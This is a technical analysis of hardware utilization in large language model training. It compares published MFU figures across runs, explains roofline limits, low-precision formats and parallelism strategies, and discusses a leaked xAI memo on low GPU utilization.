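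| Beam 501B (Reflection) | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | Mixture-of-experts | BF16 | 21% steady, 18% over executed steps | Reported |
| BaGuaLu-2 1.04T (Tsinghua University) | 2026 | 12,288, maker unnamed | Mixture-of-experts | BF16 | 35% | Reported |
| Internal 2T model (Nvidia) | 2026 | 12,288 GB300 | Mixture-of-experts | MXFP8 | 47% of BF16 peak, 24% of FP8 peak | Derived from reported speed |

The MegaScale, BaGuaLu-2 and Nvidia figures come from tests of training systems, so they may be higher than those systems would achieve in a run that lasted for weeks and produced a finished model.

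### How much is counting, and how much is the chip?

The utilization figures for the FP8 runs depend heavily on the choice of peak. Each GB300 did 1,060 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic in Nvidia's test, more than twice the figure of about 470 TFLOP/s in Reflection's run. But measured against the peak of the format each run used, utilization was similar, at 24% for Nvidia and 21% for Reflection.

Counting conventions matter much less for the 16-bit runs. For example, Reflection leaves attention out of its count, but attention made up only about 2% of Beam's arithmetic in pretraining, so including it would raise the 21% by less than half a percentage point. The range from 21% to 55% therefore needs another explanation.

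Chip generation explains some of the variation in utilization. The 16-bit peak rose from 125 TFLOP/s on the V100 to 312 on the A100, 989 on the H100 and at least 2,250 on the GB300, and it is harder to keep a faster chip supplied with data. When Meta moved from A100s for LLaMA to H100s for Llama 3, the peak per chip rose 3.2-fold, but the achieved speed per chip rose only about 2.6-fold, from 154 to around 400 TFLOP/s. The Llama 3 run also used at least four times as many chips, so some of the shortfall may be due to scale.

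But utilization varies almost as much within a single chip generation as across the whole table. EngGPT2, Megatron-Turing NLG, LLaMA and MegaScale all ran in 16-bit formats on A100-generation chips, with utilization of 21%, 30%, 49% and 55%, respectively. GPT-3 and Beam have nearly the same MFU, although each of Beam's chips performed about 18 times as many FLOP per second.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

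The dense models since 2022 all reached at least 38% utilization. The mixture-of-experts models that ran in 16-bit formats reached 21% to 35%. A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic for each parameter that the chips have to store and move, and it also has to send tokens to their experts and back.

Huawei's two models come closest to a controlled comparison, since the company trained both on Ascend chips within a short period. The mixture-of-experts model's MFU was about two-fifths lower than the dense model's, even though Huawei had designed it to suit the hardware. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's engineers used simulations to choose model dimensions that would keep the chips' matrix circuits busy and balance computation with communication.

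Zhai and colleagues held the total number of expert parameters fixed and found that MFU was higher when more parameters were active. This may be one reason Nvidia's test model, with 130 billion active parameters, did well for a mixture-of-experts model. A model's shape also affects training speed. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that when China Telecom's engineers compared two versions of a 285-billion-parameter model on Ascend chips, the version with 45 wider layers trained about 10% faster than the one with 60 narrower layers.

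It's hard to say how much of the gap in the table comes from model type, because most of the mixture-of-experts runs are also more recent and several used faster chips.

Utilization also varies between training stages of the same model. EngGPT2's average fell from 21% in pretraining to 14% when Engineering Group trained it on longer texts, and to 8% in the next stage, which used only 64 GPUs. Beam's fell from 21% to 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000. Reflection's FLOP count may exaggerate Beam's drop because it leaves out attention, which makes up more of the arithmetic as texts get longer. A single figure reported for a model usually refers to its main pretraining stage.

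### Does utilization fall with scale?

Utilization falls only slightly as a cluster grows if the model is large and the batch grows with the cluster. When Fan and colleagues tripled a cluster from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs and kept the work per GPU constant, speed per GPU fell from 1,079 to 1,060 TFLOP/s, a loss of under 2%. When they doubled the cluster from 6,144 GPUs without enlarging the batch, each GPU had half as much work per step, and its speed fell by 8%. Meta's utilization on Llama 3 fell by two percentage points when it doubled the number of H100s. Zhai and colleagues averaged 32.9% utilization over tests on 128 to 12,288 GPUs and reached 35% on the largest cluster, though they also used larger models on larger clusters.

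Small models can do well or badly, and here the number of chips may matter more:

- *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 48–52% for Romanian-language models with 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters on just four H100s. Utilization was lower for a 160-million-parameter model, and also for a 6-billion-parameter one.
- *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives about 39% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 80 of Nvidia's GH200s and 42% for a 3-billion-parameter model on 160.
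- *Mecellem Models* (2026) gives a median of 20–21% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on up to 400 H100s, even after excluding the time spent on checkpoints and validation.

The three teams used chips with the same basic design, and the teams that used more chips reported lower utilization. This may be because a small model spread over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with little to compute between data exchanges. But the teams also used different software and settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of chip count.

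### What engineering can change

The best evidence of how engineering affects utilization comes from comparisons where the hardware and model are nearly the same. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, reached 30.2% utilization on 2,240 A100s. Korthikanti and colleagues at Nvidia later measured 54.2% for a model of the same size on the same number of A100s. Their figure comes from a benchmark, but neither chip generation nor scale can explain the 24-point gap.

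ByteDance found that MegaScale trained 1.34 times as fast as Nvidia's Megatron-LM software on the same cluster, which implies that Megatron-LM reached about 41% utilization. Part of the speedup came from changes to the model, such as restricting attention to a window of nearby tokens.

Memory settings can also affect utilization considerably. Zhai and colleagues trained a 423-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs using an existing training program with two different memory settings. Repeating the forward pass of every layer to save memory gave an MFU of 24.6%. Repeating only some operations gave 30.0%, but training crashed when too many tokens went to the same experts. Their own system, which adjusts memory use during training, ran 13–14% faster on average than the two existing systems they compared it with.

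Some optimizations help more on larger clusters. China Telecom's engineers reserved some of the host computers' CPU cores for training so that background tasks would not delay the Ascend chips. This raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192.

In these comparisons, better engineering made training 1.01 to 1.8 times as fast on the same chips. The largest speedup is about the same size as the gap between Huawei's dense and mixture-of-experts models. So a low MFU for a run like Beam's doesn't show that its engineers did poorly. A fair comparison would need another team's result with a similar model on the same chips.

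### The xAI memo

The lowest figure for any frontier developer comes from a leaked internal memo at xAI. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described the memo in spring 2026. It was written by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had taken over as president of xAI, which SpaceX had bought that February. Nicolls told staff that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors and that the training performance of its compute was "embarrassingly low". The company planned to improve it significantly within two months.

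The Information then reported 11% utilization for xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, citing a person who had seen the data in the memo. The figure covered only "recent weeks". By comparison, a researcher at a rival company said most competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether the average included idle chips. Nicolls's complaint about training performance suggests that jobs were running slowly, while The Information's point about lulls between experiments suggests that chips were idle. If the average covered only chips that were running jobs, those jobs were extremely inefficient. If it covered all the GPUs and jobs ran at a respectable 35% utilization, only about 31% of the chips were busy. If jobs ran at 20%, about 55% were busy.

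Several other things are unclear:

- If xAI divided by the FP8 peak, 11% corresponds to 22% of the BF16 peak.
- The 500,000 GPUs may include some that were serving the company's chatbot, Grok, to users. Chips that generate text tend to have a low MFU for reasons unrelated to training.
- A few weeks may be unrepresentative, especially at a company that was reorganizing its engineering teams.

Later retellings made the comparison with other companies look firmer than it was. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a personal blog's short summary of The Information's reporting, gives other labs a "typical 40% utilization", whereas the original reporting described a level that rivals struggled to exceed. It also says that some teams reran completed tests to make their usage look higher. If that happened, part of the 11% was wasted too. Wccftech's headline credited Meta and Google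 with 43–46% "from their fleets", but those numbers match Meta's best result for Llama 3 and Google's for PaLM, which are figures for individual training runs.

If xAI's 11% is a fleet average, it should be compared with other fleet averages, such as the 20% that Pedersen and colleagues found at Nvidia. xAI's utilization would be about half that, which is still poor.

A large fleet can do a lot of computing even at a low MFU. If xAI's GPUs were H100s and H200s, as Wccftech reports, and the 11% refers to their BF16 peak, they delivered about 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, eight times the throughput of Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s.

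### Is utilization improving?

Epoch AI found that utilization rose 1.1-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2) among the 22 leading models for which it had estimates. The compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year, and rising utilization would account for about 7% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The main drivers were the number of chips, which grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs (1.5-fold) and the speed of the chips (1.4-fold). Epoch AI left utilization out of its final analysis because the sample and the trend were both small.

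Differences within the interval compound over time. Starting from GPT-3's 21%, utilization after five years would be unchanged at the bottom of the range, 34% if it grew 1.1-fold per year, and 53% if it grew 1.2-fold. The data are therefore compatible with both no progress and a rise to nearly the highest figure in the table.

Epoch AI calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing models at random from its sample and refitting the trend each time. The interval shows how much the result depends on which of the sampled models are included. It can't correct for differences between models that have utilization estimates and those that don't.

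In the table, utilization clearly rises from GPT-3 to MegaScale and then falls. Of the runs since 2025, only Huawei's dense model got above 50%. Developers have moved to mixture-of-experts models, faster chips and FP8, all of which can lower MFU while making training cheaper or faster, so the fall doesn't mean that engineers have become worse at using chips. Training the same model on the same chips every year would show a trend in engineering skill more clearly.

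### Who publishes, and who doesn't

Developers choose whether to publish utilization, and they have more reason to do so when it is high. A high MFU gives a paper about a new training system a strong main result to report, as it did for MegaScale. The figures in the table are therefore probably higher than those of a typical large run. Nvidia's fleet average of about 20% supports this, since it includes ordinary, unpublished jobs.

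Most frontier laboratories publish no utilization figures for their current models, so the table gives little evidence of how efficiently OpenAI or Anthropic trains today. OpenAI's only entry is for GPT-3, a 2020 model, and people outside the company calculated that figure.

Even detailed engineering papers sometimes omit the absolute level of utilization. Pedersen and colleagues followed a pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs for 711 hours, but their chart shows MFU only as a percentage of its average. Readers can see how much utilization varied, but not whether it was 20% or 40%. China Telecom's engineers likewise describe many of their improvements as percentage gains over an earlier setup, which could have been fast or slow.

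Even the peak throughput of Ascend chips can be hard to determine. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on Huawei's clusters, calculated the peak that the software had used, about 353 TFLOP/s per chip, from the speeds and MFU values in the training logs. An outsider who had only the training speed would have to guess the peak.

Reflection and Engineering Group are exceptions because both published averages as well as their best figures, and included the later stages in which utilization dropped. This makes their utilization look worse than that of developers who reported a single good number. Leaks are biased toward low utilization, since a memo about normal utilization would have been unlikely to make the news.

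## Why can a healthy chip not run at its peak speed?

The highest utilization reported for any large run, ByteDance's 55%, left nearly half of the chips' peak unused. In a large cluster, some of the loss comes from chips waiting for one another, but a data-center GPU running alone also falls well short of its specified peak. Its matrix circuits sit idle while data arrives from memory and while the chip does work other than matrix multiplication. When the circuits are busy, they often run at a reduced clock speed because a fully loaded chip would otherwise exceed its power limit.

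### Arithmetic per byte

An accelerator stores weights and intermediate results in memory chips beside the processor and must fetch them before computing with them. An H100 can move 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to or from this memory and perform 989 × 10^12 BF16 operations per second. The ratio, about 295 FLOP per byte, is the break-even point. If a calculation does less arithmetic than that for each byte it moves, the matrix circuits have to wait for memory, no matter how good the program is.

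Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced this way of reasoning in 2009 as the roofline model. A slide deck from AMD (2022) gives the model's two limits, which combine into one formula:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (FLOP per byte × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of speed against FLOP per byte, the limit slopes upward until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. AMD gives the example of adding a constant to every number in a list, which falls far down the slope. Each addition reads 4 bytes and writes 4, so the calculation does one-eighth of an operation per byte. On an H100, memory would limit it to 0.42 TFLOP/s, or 0.04% of the BF16 peak.

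Large matrix multiplications do far more arithmetic per byte because they use each number many times. According to the blog post *How fast can an LLM go?*, multiplying a D × F weight matrix by the data for B tokens takes 2BDF FLOP and moves n × (BD + DF + BF) bytes, where n is the number of bytes per value. The 8-billion-parameter model that Hu (2026) trained on Nvidia's GB200 GPUs in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* has a 4,096 × 14,336 weight matrix. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens in BF16, multiplying by this matrix takes 962 billion FLOP and moves 419 million bytes, or about 2,300 FLOP per byte. This is nearly eight times the H100's break-even point.

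With fewer than about 325 tokens, the same multiplication falls below break-even, because the chip still has to fetch the whole weight matrix but does very little arithmetic with it. Dense models rarely have this problem in pretraining, but mixture-of-experts models can. If a layer sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, a batch of 8,192 tokens gives each expert only 256 tokens on average. Collecting tokens from many chips makes the experts' batches larger but requires more communication.

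### Break-even points on newer chips

The same division works for any chip. The TPU figures below come from the specifications that Jouppi and colleagues published.

| Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even in BF16 (FLOP per byte) | Break-even in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 275 | 1.2 | 229 | no FP8 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 2.8 | 166 | 166 |
| Ironwood TPU | 2,307 | 7.3 | 316 | 632 |
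| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | no FP8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 590 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 313 | 625 |

The break-even point doesn't rise with every generation. It fell with the TPU v5p, which has more than twice the memory bandwidth of its predecessor. Over the longer run, though, arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. From the TPU v2 of 2017, which had a break-even point of 66, to Ironwood, peak BF16 speed rose about 50-fold and memory bandwidth about tenfold.

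A higher break-even point has little effect on large matrix multiplications, which easily exceed 316 FLOP per byte, but it lowers utilization through the other operations in the training step. Suppose an A100 spends 70% of a step on matrix multiplication and 30% on operations limited by memory bandwidth. An H100 could run the first part 3.2 times as fast but the second only 1.7 times as fast. The whole step would be 2.5 times as fast, and MFU would fall by about a fifth. Meta's achieved speed per chip rose by a similar factor, about 2.6, between LLaMA and Llama 3, but the 70/30 split is only an illustration, and Meta changed much more than the chip.

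### Inside a transformer layer

In a transformer layer, the chip's arithmetic speed sets the pace for multiplications by the large weight matrices, both those that prepare the inputs and outputs of attention and those of the feedforward block. Memory sets the pace for most of the steps in between:

- normalization, which rescales each token's numbers
- the activation function, which the feedforward block applies to each number separately
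- residual additions, which add a block's output to its input
- position encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text.

The optimizer, which updates the weights at the end of a step, also moves a lot of data for little arithmetic. It runs only once per step, so it takes a small share of the step's time if the batch is large.

Attention can be limited by either memory traffic or arithmetic, depending on how it is programmed. If each head represents a token with 128 numbers, every comparison between two tokens takes about 512 operations in the forward pass. A simple program writes each comparison score to memory and reads it back to compute a weight, then writes the weight and reads it back. In BF16, this moves 8 bytes per comparison, which gives 64 FLOP per byte, well below break-even. FlashAttention, a widely used method, processes the comparisons in small blocks and keeps the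 scores in the processor's own fast memory, so arithmetic becomes the main limit.

We can estimate how much time the small steps add for the model that Hu trained. Its feedforward block has three matrices of the size given above, and an H100 at peak speed would need 2.9 milliseconds to multiply them by the data for 8,192 tokens. Between those multiplications, the activation function reads two large arrays and writes a third, about 705 million bytes in all. This takes 0.21 milliseconds, which adds 7% to the time but almost nothing to the FLOP count. Engineers avoid much of this delay by fusing operations, so that one program applies the activation function while the numbers are still on the processor.

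### Awkward sizes and short operations

A chip pads incomplete tiles with zeros, and how much arithmetic this wastes depends on the size of the matrices. With tiles of 128 × 256, a 4,096 × 4,096 result fits exactly. A 4,100 × 4,100 result needs an extra row and an extra column of tiles, so the chip does 9% more arithmetic than necessary. For a 300 × 300 result, it does more than twice the necessary arithmetic.

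Pedersen and colleagues measured this overhead on H100s and GB200s. For square matrices with at least 4,096 rows, it averaged 2–3% when the size was a multiple of 128 and around 5% when the size was random. Below 512 rows, it could exceed 50%. Sizes that are multiples of 128 can still cause waste because the software chooses among several tile shapes and often processes tiles in groups, so it also has to round up to whole groups.

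The H100 also has to divide the tiles among its 132 processor blocks. If a multiplication has 140 equal tiles and each block handles one at a time, eight tiles remain for a second round, and 124 blocks sit idle while it runs.

A GPU can also sit idle between very short operations, because the host computer's CPU has to launch each one, which typically takes a few microseconds. The CPU can queue launches in advance, so the GPU doesn't have to wait as long as its operations are long enough. The 4,096 × 14,336 multiplication takes about a millisecond on an H100. But in a small model, multiplying a 512 × 512 weight matrix by the data for 2,048 tokens takes only about one microsecond of arithmetic, so the GPU could finish before the next launch arrives.

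Merging operations helps here too. *Quartet II* (2026), a study of training in a 4-bit format, found it worthwhile to combine three of the attention block's multiplications into one launch when training a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Large models can also face CPU delays. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that engineers working on the trillion-parameter Ling-1T removed redundant checks and padding steps to reduce CPU work.

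### Power and heat

Power limits slow the H100's clock even more than they slowed the A100s in Google's tests. Pedersen and colleagues ran a large BF16 multiplication continuously on an H100 and sampled the clock a thousand times per second. The clock speed varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, compared with the 1,830 MHz used to calculate the specified peak. At that average, the chip could deliver at most 731 TFLOP/s, or 74% of its peak, even if its matrix circuits were active on every cycle.

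Cooling affects a chip's rated peak. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists three versions of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU with different BF16 peaks. The air-cooled B100 draws 700 watts and peaks at 1,750 TFLOP/s. The B200 reaches 2,250 TFLOP/s with more power and a faster clock, and the liquid-cooled version in the GB200 system reaches 2,500 TFLOP/s.

While training Llama 3 405B, Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected how the GPUs adjusted their voltage and clock speed. On 16,384 GPUs, a 2% drop is equivalent to losing about 330 of them.

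### The ceiling for plain matrix multiplication

Engineers can measure a more realistic maximum by having a chip multiply matrices of many sizes and recording the highest speed. An online engineering handbook gives 794.5 TFLOP/s for the H100 in BF16, which is 80% of the specified peak.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of its training runs with both the specified peak and the achievable one. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 128 H100s. Each GPU averaged 558 TFLOP/s, which was 56% of the specified peak and 70% of the achievable peak.

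However, the 558 TFLOP/s includes recomputation. According to the paper, the GPUs performed 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of six, mainly because they repeated parts of the forward pass. The 56% is therefore an HFU, although O'Brien and colleagues call it an MFU. By the 6-FLOP rule, the GPUs did useful arithmetic at about 402 TFLOP/s, or 41% of the specified peak and 51% of the achievable peak.

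The achievable figure isn't a hard limit either. The handbook's test averages 100 repetitions after a short warm-up and reports the speed at the fastest matrix size. Its result for the H100 is above the 731 TFLOP/s that the clock speed in Pedersen and colleagues' test would allow, probably because the power limit constrains a short test with smaller matrices less. A training run that lasts for weeks doesn't have this advantage, and its matrices can't all be the ideal size.

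The maximum achievable speed of Nvidia's data-center chips has fallen as a share of their specified peak with each recent generation, from 87% on the A100 to 80% on the H100 and 73% on the GB200. This explains some of the decline in MFU on newer hardware. Meta's utilization fell from about 49% of the specified peak for LLaMA on A100s to 40% for Llama 3 on H100s, but as a share of the achievable peak it fell only from 57% to 50%.

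Other manufacturers' chips vary even more. In the handbook's tests, Intel's Gaudi 2 reached 97% of its BF16 peak and AMD's MI300X only 51%. AMD calls the highest rate a chip can reach in practice "max-achievable FLOPs", and *Posts by Ben Sander* explains that it depends on software efficiency as well as clock speed. Better software can therefore raise it.

Chips with a modest peak can get much closer to it. *Quartet II* reports an MFU of 92% for BF16 training on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Such cards have much lower peaks than data-center chips; *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with consumer cards, puts the H100's BF16 peak at six times that of the RTX 4090. Training on a single card also avoids time spent waiting for other chips.

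### Why halving the bits doesn't double the speed

Lower-precision formats raise the peak for matrix multiplication but leave much of the other work as slow as before. Amdahl's law, a standard formula for speeding up part of a program, shows the effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that share runs. Suppose a BF16 run has an MFU of 40% and spends 70% of its time on matrix multiplication. On a GB200, the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak, and the FP4 peak is four times the BF16 peak.

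| Format | Calculation | Speed-up | MFU against that format's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | starting point | 1.0 | 40% |
| FP8 | 1 / (0.30 + 0.70/2) | 1.54 | 31% |
| FP4 | 1 / (0.30 + 0.70/4) | 2.11 | 21% |

Training gets faster at each step while utilization falls. Even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would make this run only 3.3 times as fast.

Real runs usually gain less than this, partly because matrix multiplication itself doesn't speed up by the full factor. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests of large multiplications on a GB200, FP8 was 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and the 4-bit format NVFP4 was 3.4 times as fast.

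Some multiplications also stay in BF16 to protect accuracy. *LLMQ* lists the arithmetic for a model with 7 billion parameters as 39.2 billion operations in FP8 and 3.9 billion in BF16. If time depended only on this arithmetic, FP8 would make training 83% faster. The measured gain was about 50% for large enough models.

Converting numbers to fewer bits also takes extra work. The software groups the numbers, finds a scale for each group so that its values fit the format's narrow range, then rounds and packs them. It often has to do this twice for the same array, because the forward and backward passes read the data in different orders. In standard NVFP4, one of the scales depends on the largest value in the whole array, so packing can't start until the chip has examined all of it.

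Larger models tend to gain more from FP8 because their matrix multiplications take up more of the step, while the conversion overhead grows more slowly. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports 15–18% higher throughput than BF16 for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 34–40% for models with 8 billion. *TorchAO* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to 1.43 times for a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,920 Nvidia H200s and up to 1.5 times for a 405-billion-parameter model on 512 H100s.

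But size isn't enough by itself. Ling-1T's MFU was 15% higher in FP8 than in BF16, which presumably means training was 15% faster and the engineers calculated both figures from the same peak. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) found that FP8 cut training time by 7–22% for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, depending on text length and how the team divided the work among chips. These gains are well below the twofold advantage over BF16 that Nvidia's *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) gives for its 8-bit format on Blackwell GPUs.

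FP4 results follow the same pattern. On Nvidia's B200, *Quartet II* measured speed-ups over BF16 from 1.48 times for a 3.3-billion-parameter model to 1.68 times for an 11-billion-parameter model. On the RTX 5090, the smaller model trained 1.85 times as fast as with BF16, and about 60% of the remaining time went to operations that FP4 didn't affect.

Keeping even a few layers in BF16 loses much of the speedup from running the rest in FP4. If 15% of the matrix arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, matrix multiplication as a whole speeds up only 2.8-fold. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested this on a GB200 with an 8-billion-parameter model in which 16 of 112 weight matrices stayed in BF16. Switching those to FP4 and dropping a step that spreads out extreme values raised throughput by 21%. The test left out the optimizer and communication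 between chips, so a full run would probably gain less.

Better software can recover some of the lost speed. Hu's BF16 version processed 18,800 tokens per second per GPU, and Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software raised this to 27,600. Hu then fused the conversion steps with the operations around them and reached 37,900, about twice the BF16 speed. Part of the gain came from using less memory than the BF16 version, which meant repeating less of the forward pass.

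A slightly slower version, at 37,200 tokens per second, had an MFU of 86.3% against the BF16 peak. Against the FP4 peak, its MFU was only about 22%, while the BF16 version's MFU works out to about 44% against the BF16 peak. This FP4 version trained twice as fast as the BF16 version at half the utilization, but its training loss ended 2.1% higher.

Lower precision can also fail to raise throughput at all, as in Nvidia's run on 6,144 GB200s, probably because something other than matrix arithmetic limited that run's speed.

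## How much is lost to communication, and how far does the parallelism strategy matter?

Chips in a large cluster also lose time waiting for data from one another. *Piper* (2026), a paper on training mixture-of-experts models, separates this loss from the losses inside each chip by writing MFU as a product:

MFU = utilization while computing × share of the step spent computing

A chip that reaches 60% of its peak while computing, but computes for only 75% of each step, has an MFU of 45%. The share of each step spent computing depends heavily on how engineers divide the model among the chips. A poor division can reduce training speed by a third on the same hardware. In mixture-of-experts models, communication between chips can take up to 60% of training time before engineers optimize it.

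### What each strategy sends

Nvidia's GPUs come in groups with fast internal links, called NVLink, and a slower network connects the groups. In the GB300 clusters that Fan and colleagues used, a group has 72 GPUs, and each GPU has 900 GB/s of bandwidth within the group but only 100 GB/s outside it. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on servers with eight H100s, each with a network link of 50 GB/s. In *Piper*'s tests, when every GPU sent data to every other GPU, bandwidth dropped sharply as soon as the exchange involved a second server.

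Engineers therefore try to keep the most frequent exchanges on the fast links. In the table, a micro-batch is the part of a batch that a chip processes at a time, often a single sequence.

| Strategy | What chips send | How often | Usual links | What computation can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients and updated weights | Once per step, or for every micro-batch if the weights are fully split up | Network | Most of it |
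| Tensor | Intermediate results | Several times per layer for every micro-batch | NVLink | Little without special programming |
| Pipeline | Intermediate results between stages | Once per stage boundary in each pass of every micro-batch | Network | Most transfers, but not the idle time while the pipeline fills and drains |
| Context | Data that attention needs from other parts of the text | In every attention layer | NVLink if the group fits, otherwise network | Part of it |
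| Expert | Tokens to their experts, and the results back | Twice per expert layer in each pass | NVLink if the group fits, otherwise network | Part of it, and less if the experts are small |

Llama 3 405B shows how much the communication volumes differ. Meta trained 128 copies of the model on 16,384 GPUs, with each copy spread over 128 GPUs. It used eight-way tensor parallelism inside each server and 16 pipeline stages across servers. Meta published the model's dimensions and settings but not the traffic between GPUs, so the volumes below are estimates.

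Each GPU held about 3.2 billion parameters. For data parallelism, it had to send about 13 GB of 32-bit gradients and collect about 6 GB of 16-bit weights per step. At 50 GB/s, that takes about 0.4 seconds of a step that lasted a little over 6 seconds. Most of this communication can overlap with computation, because a GPU can send a layer's gradients while the backward pass is still working on earlier layers, and can collect a layer's weights before using them.

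Tensor parallelism moves far more data. Fan and colleagues count five exchanges per micro-batch for each attention or feedforward block, including both the forward and backward passes. For Llama 3, this comes to roughly 300 GB per GPU per step. Over the network, those exchanges would take about as long as the whole step, so Meta kept them inside the server. They are also hard to overlap with computation, because each exchange needs the result of the multiplication before it, and the next multiplication needs the result of the exchange.

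Pipeline parallelism requires little communication by comparison. Each GPU sent about 1 GB per step, or 9 GB if Meta divided each stage into eight parts to reduce idle time.

Meta used context parallelism only for longer texts, splitting each sequence of 131,072 tokens across 16 groups of GPUs. Before computing attention, each GPU collected the keys and values (the numbers attention uses from other tokens) for the whole sequence. Meta didn't overlap this exchange with computation, because it was short. Llama 3 has only 8 sets of keys and values for its 128 attention heads, so each GPU collected about 63 MB per layer in the forward pass. That takes 1.3 milliseconds at 50 GB/s, while the attention arithmetic takes about 11 milliseconds at the speed Meta achieved. The arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length and the exchange only in proportion to it, so the exchange takes less time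 relative to the arithmetic as texts get longer.

Many teams save memory by splitting the stored weights across the data-parallel GPUs as well, a method called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each GPU must then collect a layer's weights before using them, in both the forward and the backward pass. With one micro-batch per step, this raises the traffic to 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. With several micro-batches, the GPUs usually have to collect the weights again for each one. Meta used FSDP for Llama 3 but kept the weights in memory after the forward pass, so the GPUs didn't have to collect them again for the backward pass.

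### Idle time in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism leaves chips idle even if the transfers take no time. At the start of a step, the last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch has passed through all the earlier stages. At the end, it finishes first and waits for the others. The cost follows from four quantities:

- PP is the number of pipeline stages.
- M is the number of micro-batches that go through each pipeline in one step.
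- t is the time one stage needs for the forward and backward passes of one micro-batch.
- V is the number of parts into which each stage's layers are divided.

If the stages are undivided (V = 1), each stage does useful work for M × t. The last stage is idle for PP − 1 forward passes at the start and PP − 1 backward passes at the end, a total of (PP − 1) × t. The other stages are idle for the same total time, but at different points in the step. The ratio of idle time to useful time is therefore (PP − 1)/M.

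Dividing the stages shortens the wait. If a GPU has eight layers and V is 8, it holds eight single layers from different depths of the model instead of eight consecutive ones. A micro-batch then reaches the last GPU after passing through one layer on each of the others, so the wait is V times shorter:

idle time / useful time = (PP − 1) / (V × M)

With 16 pipeline stages and 16 micro-batches, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 15/16, or 0.94, so the GPUs are idle for almost half of the step. Splitting each stage into 8 parts lowers the ratio to 15/128, or 0.12, but each micro-batch then crosses between GPUs eight times as often.

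The formula assumes that all stages take equally long, which is hard to arrange. Fan and colleagues tested a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, on 256 GB300s. Their pipeline had 4 stages, each split into 4 parts, and used 16 micro-batches. The formula gives an idle time of 3/64 of the computing time, or 4.5% of the step. The first stage actually spent 29% of the step on transfers and waiting, mainly because the last stage had 20% more computing to do than the average stage.

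The last pipeline stage often has extra work because it computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Meta gave the first and last stages of Llama 3 one layer fewer than the others to compensate.

### Why a fixed batch lowers utilization

Developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size the model learns less from each token. If they add chips without enlarging the batch, each chip gets less work per step, but exchanging gradients and filling the pipeline take about as long as before.

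Meta's settings for Llama 3 show the effect. The batch was about 16 million tokens in every configuration.

| GPUs | Copies of the model | Tokens per sequence | Sequences per copy and step | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | 8,192 | 32 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 128 | 8,192 | 16 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 131,072 | 16 | 380 | 38% |

When Meta doubled the number of GPUs, speed per GPU fell by 7%, which Meta attributes to the smaller batch per copy of the model. Pipeline idle time could account for most of the drop. If each micro-batch was one sequence and each stage had eight parts, the ratio of idle time to computing time rose from 15/256 to 15/128, which would slow each GPU by about 5%. Meta doesn't explain the further drop in utilization to 38%, but the longer sequences in that run needed context parallelism and made it harder to divide the work evenly.

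In *MegaScale*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested ByteDance's training system over a wider range, from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs, with the batch fixed at 6,144 sequences. MegaScale's MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2%, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM's fell from 48.7% to 41.2% on the same model. These are relative losses of 7% and 15%, and pipeline idle time explains little of them. With 8 stages, 6 parts per stage and one sequence per micro-batch, it would have slowed each GPU by less than 3%. Most of the rest is probably communication that the systems could not overlap with computation, since MegaScale overlaps more of it and lost less.

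A strong-scaling test keeps the batch fixed as the cluster grows, while a weak-scaling test increases the batch with the cluster so that each chip keeps the same amount of work. Fan and colleagues measured scaling efficiency, the share of its speed that each GPU keeps as the cluster grows. It was 98.2% under weak scaling when the cluster tripled to 12,288 GPUs, and 91.7% under strong scaling when the cluster doubled to that size.

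These tests used no pipeline parallelism, so the 8% loss did not come from filling a pipeline. Each GPU on the smaller cluster processed two sequences per step instead of one, so the work done once per step, such as updating the weights, was spread over twice as many sequences.

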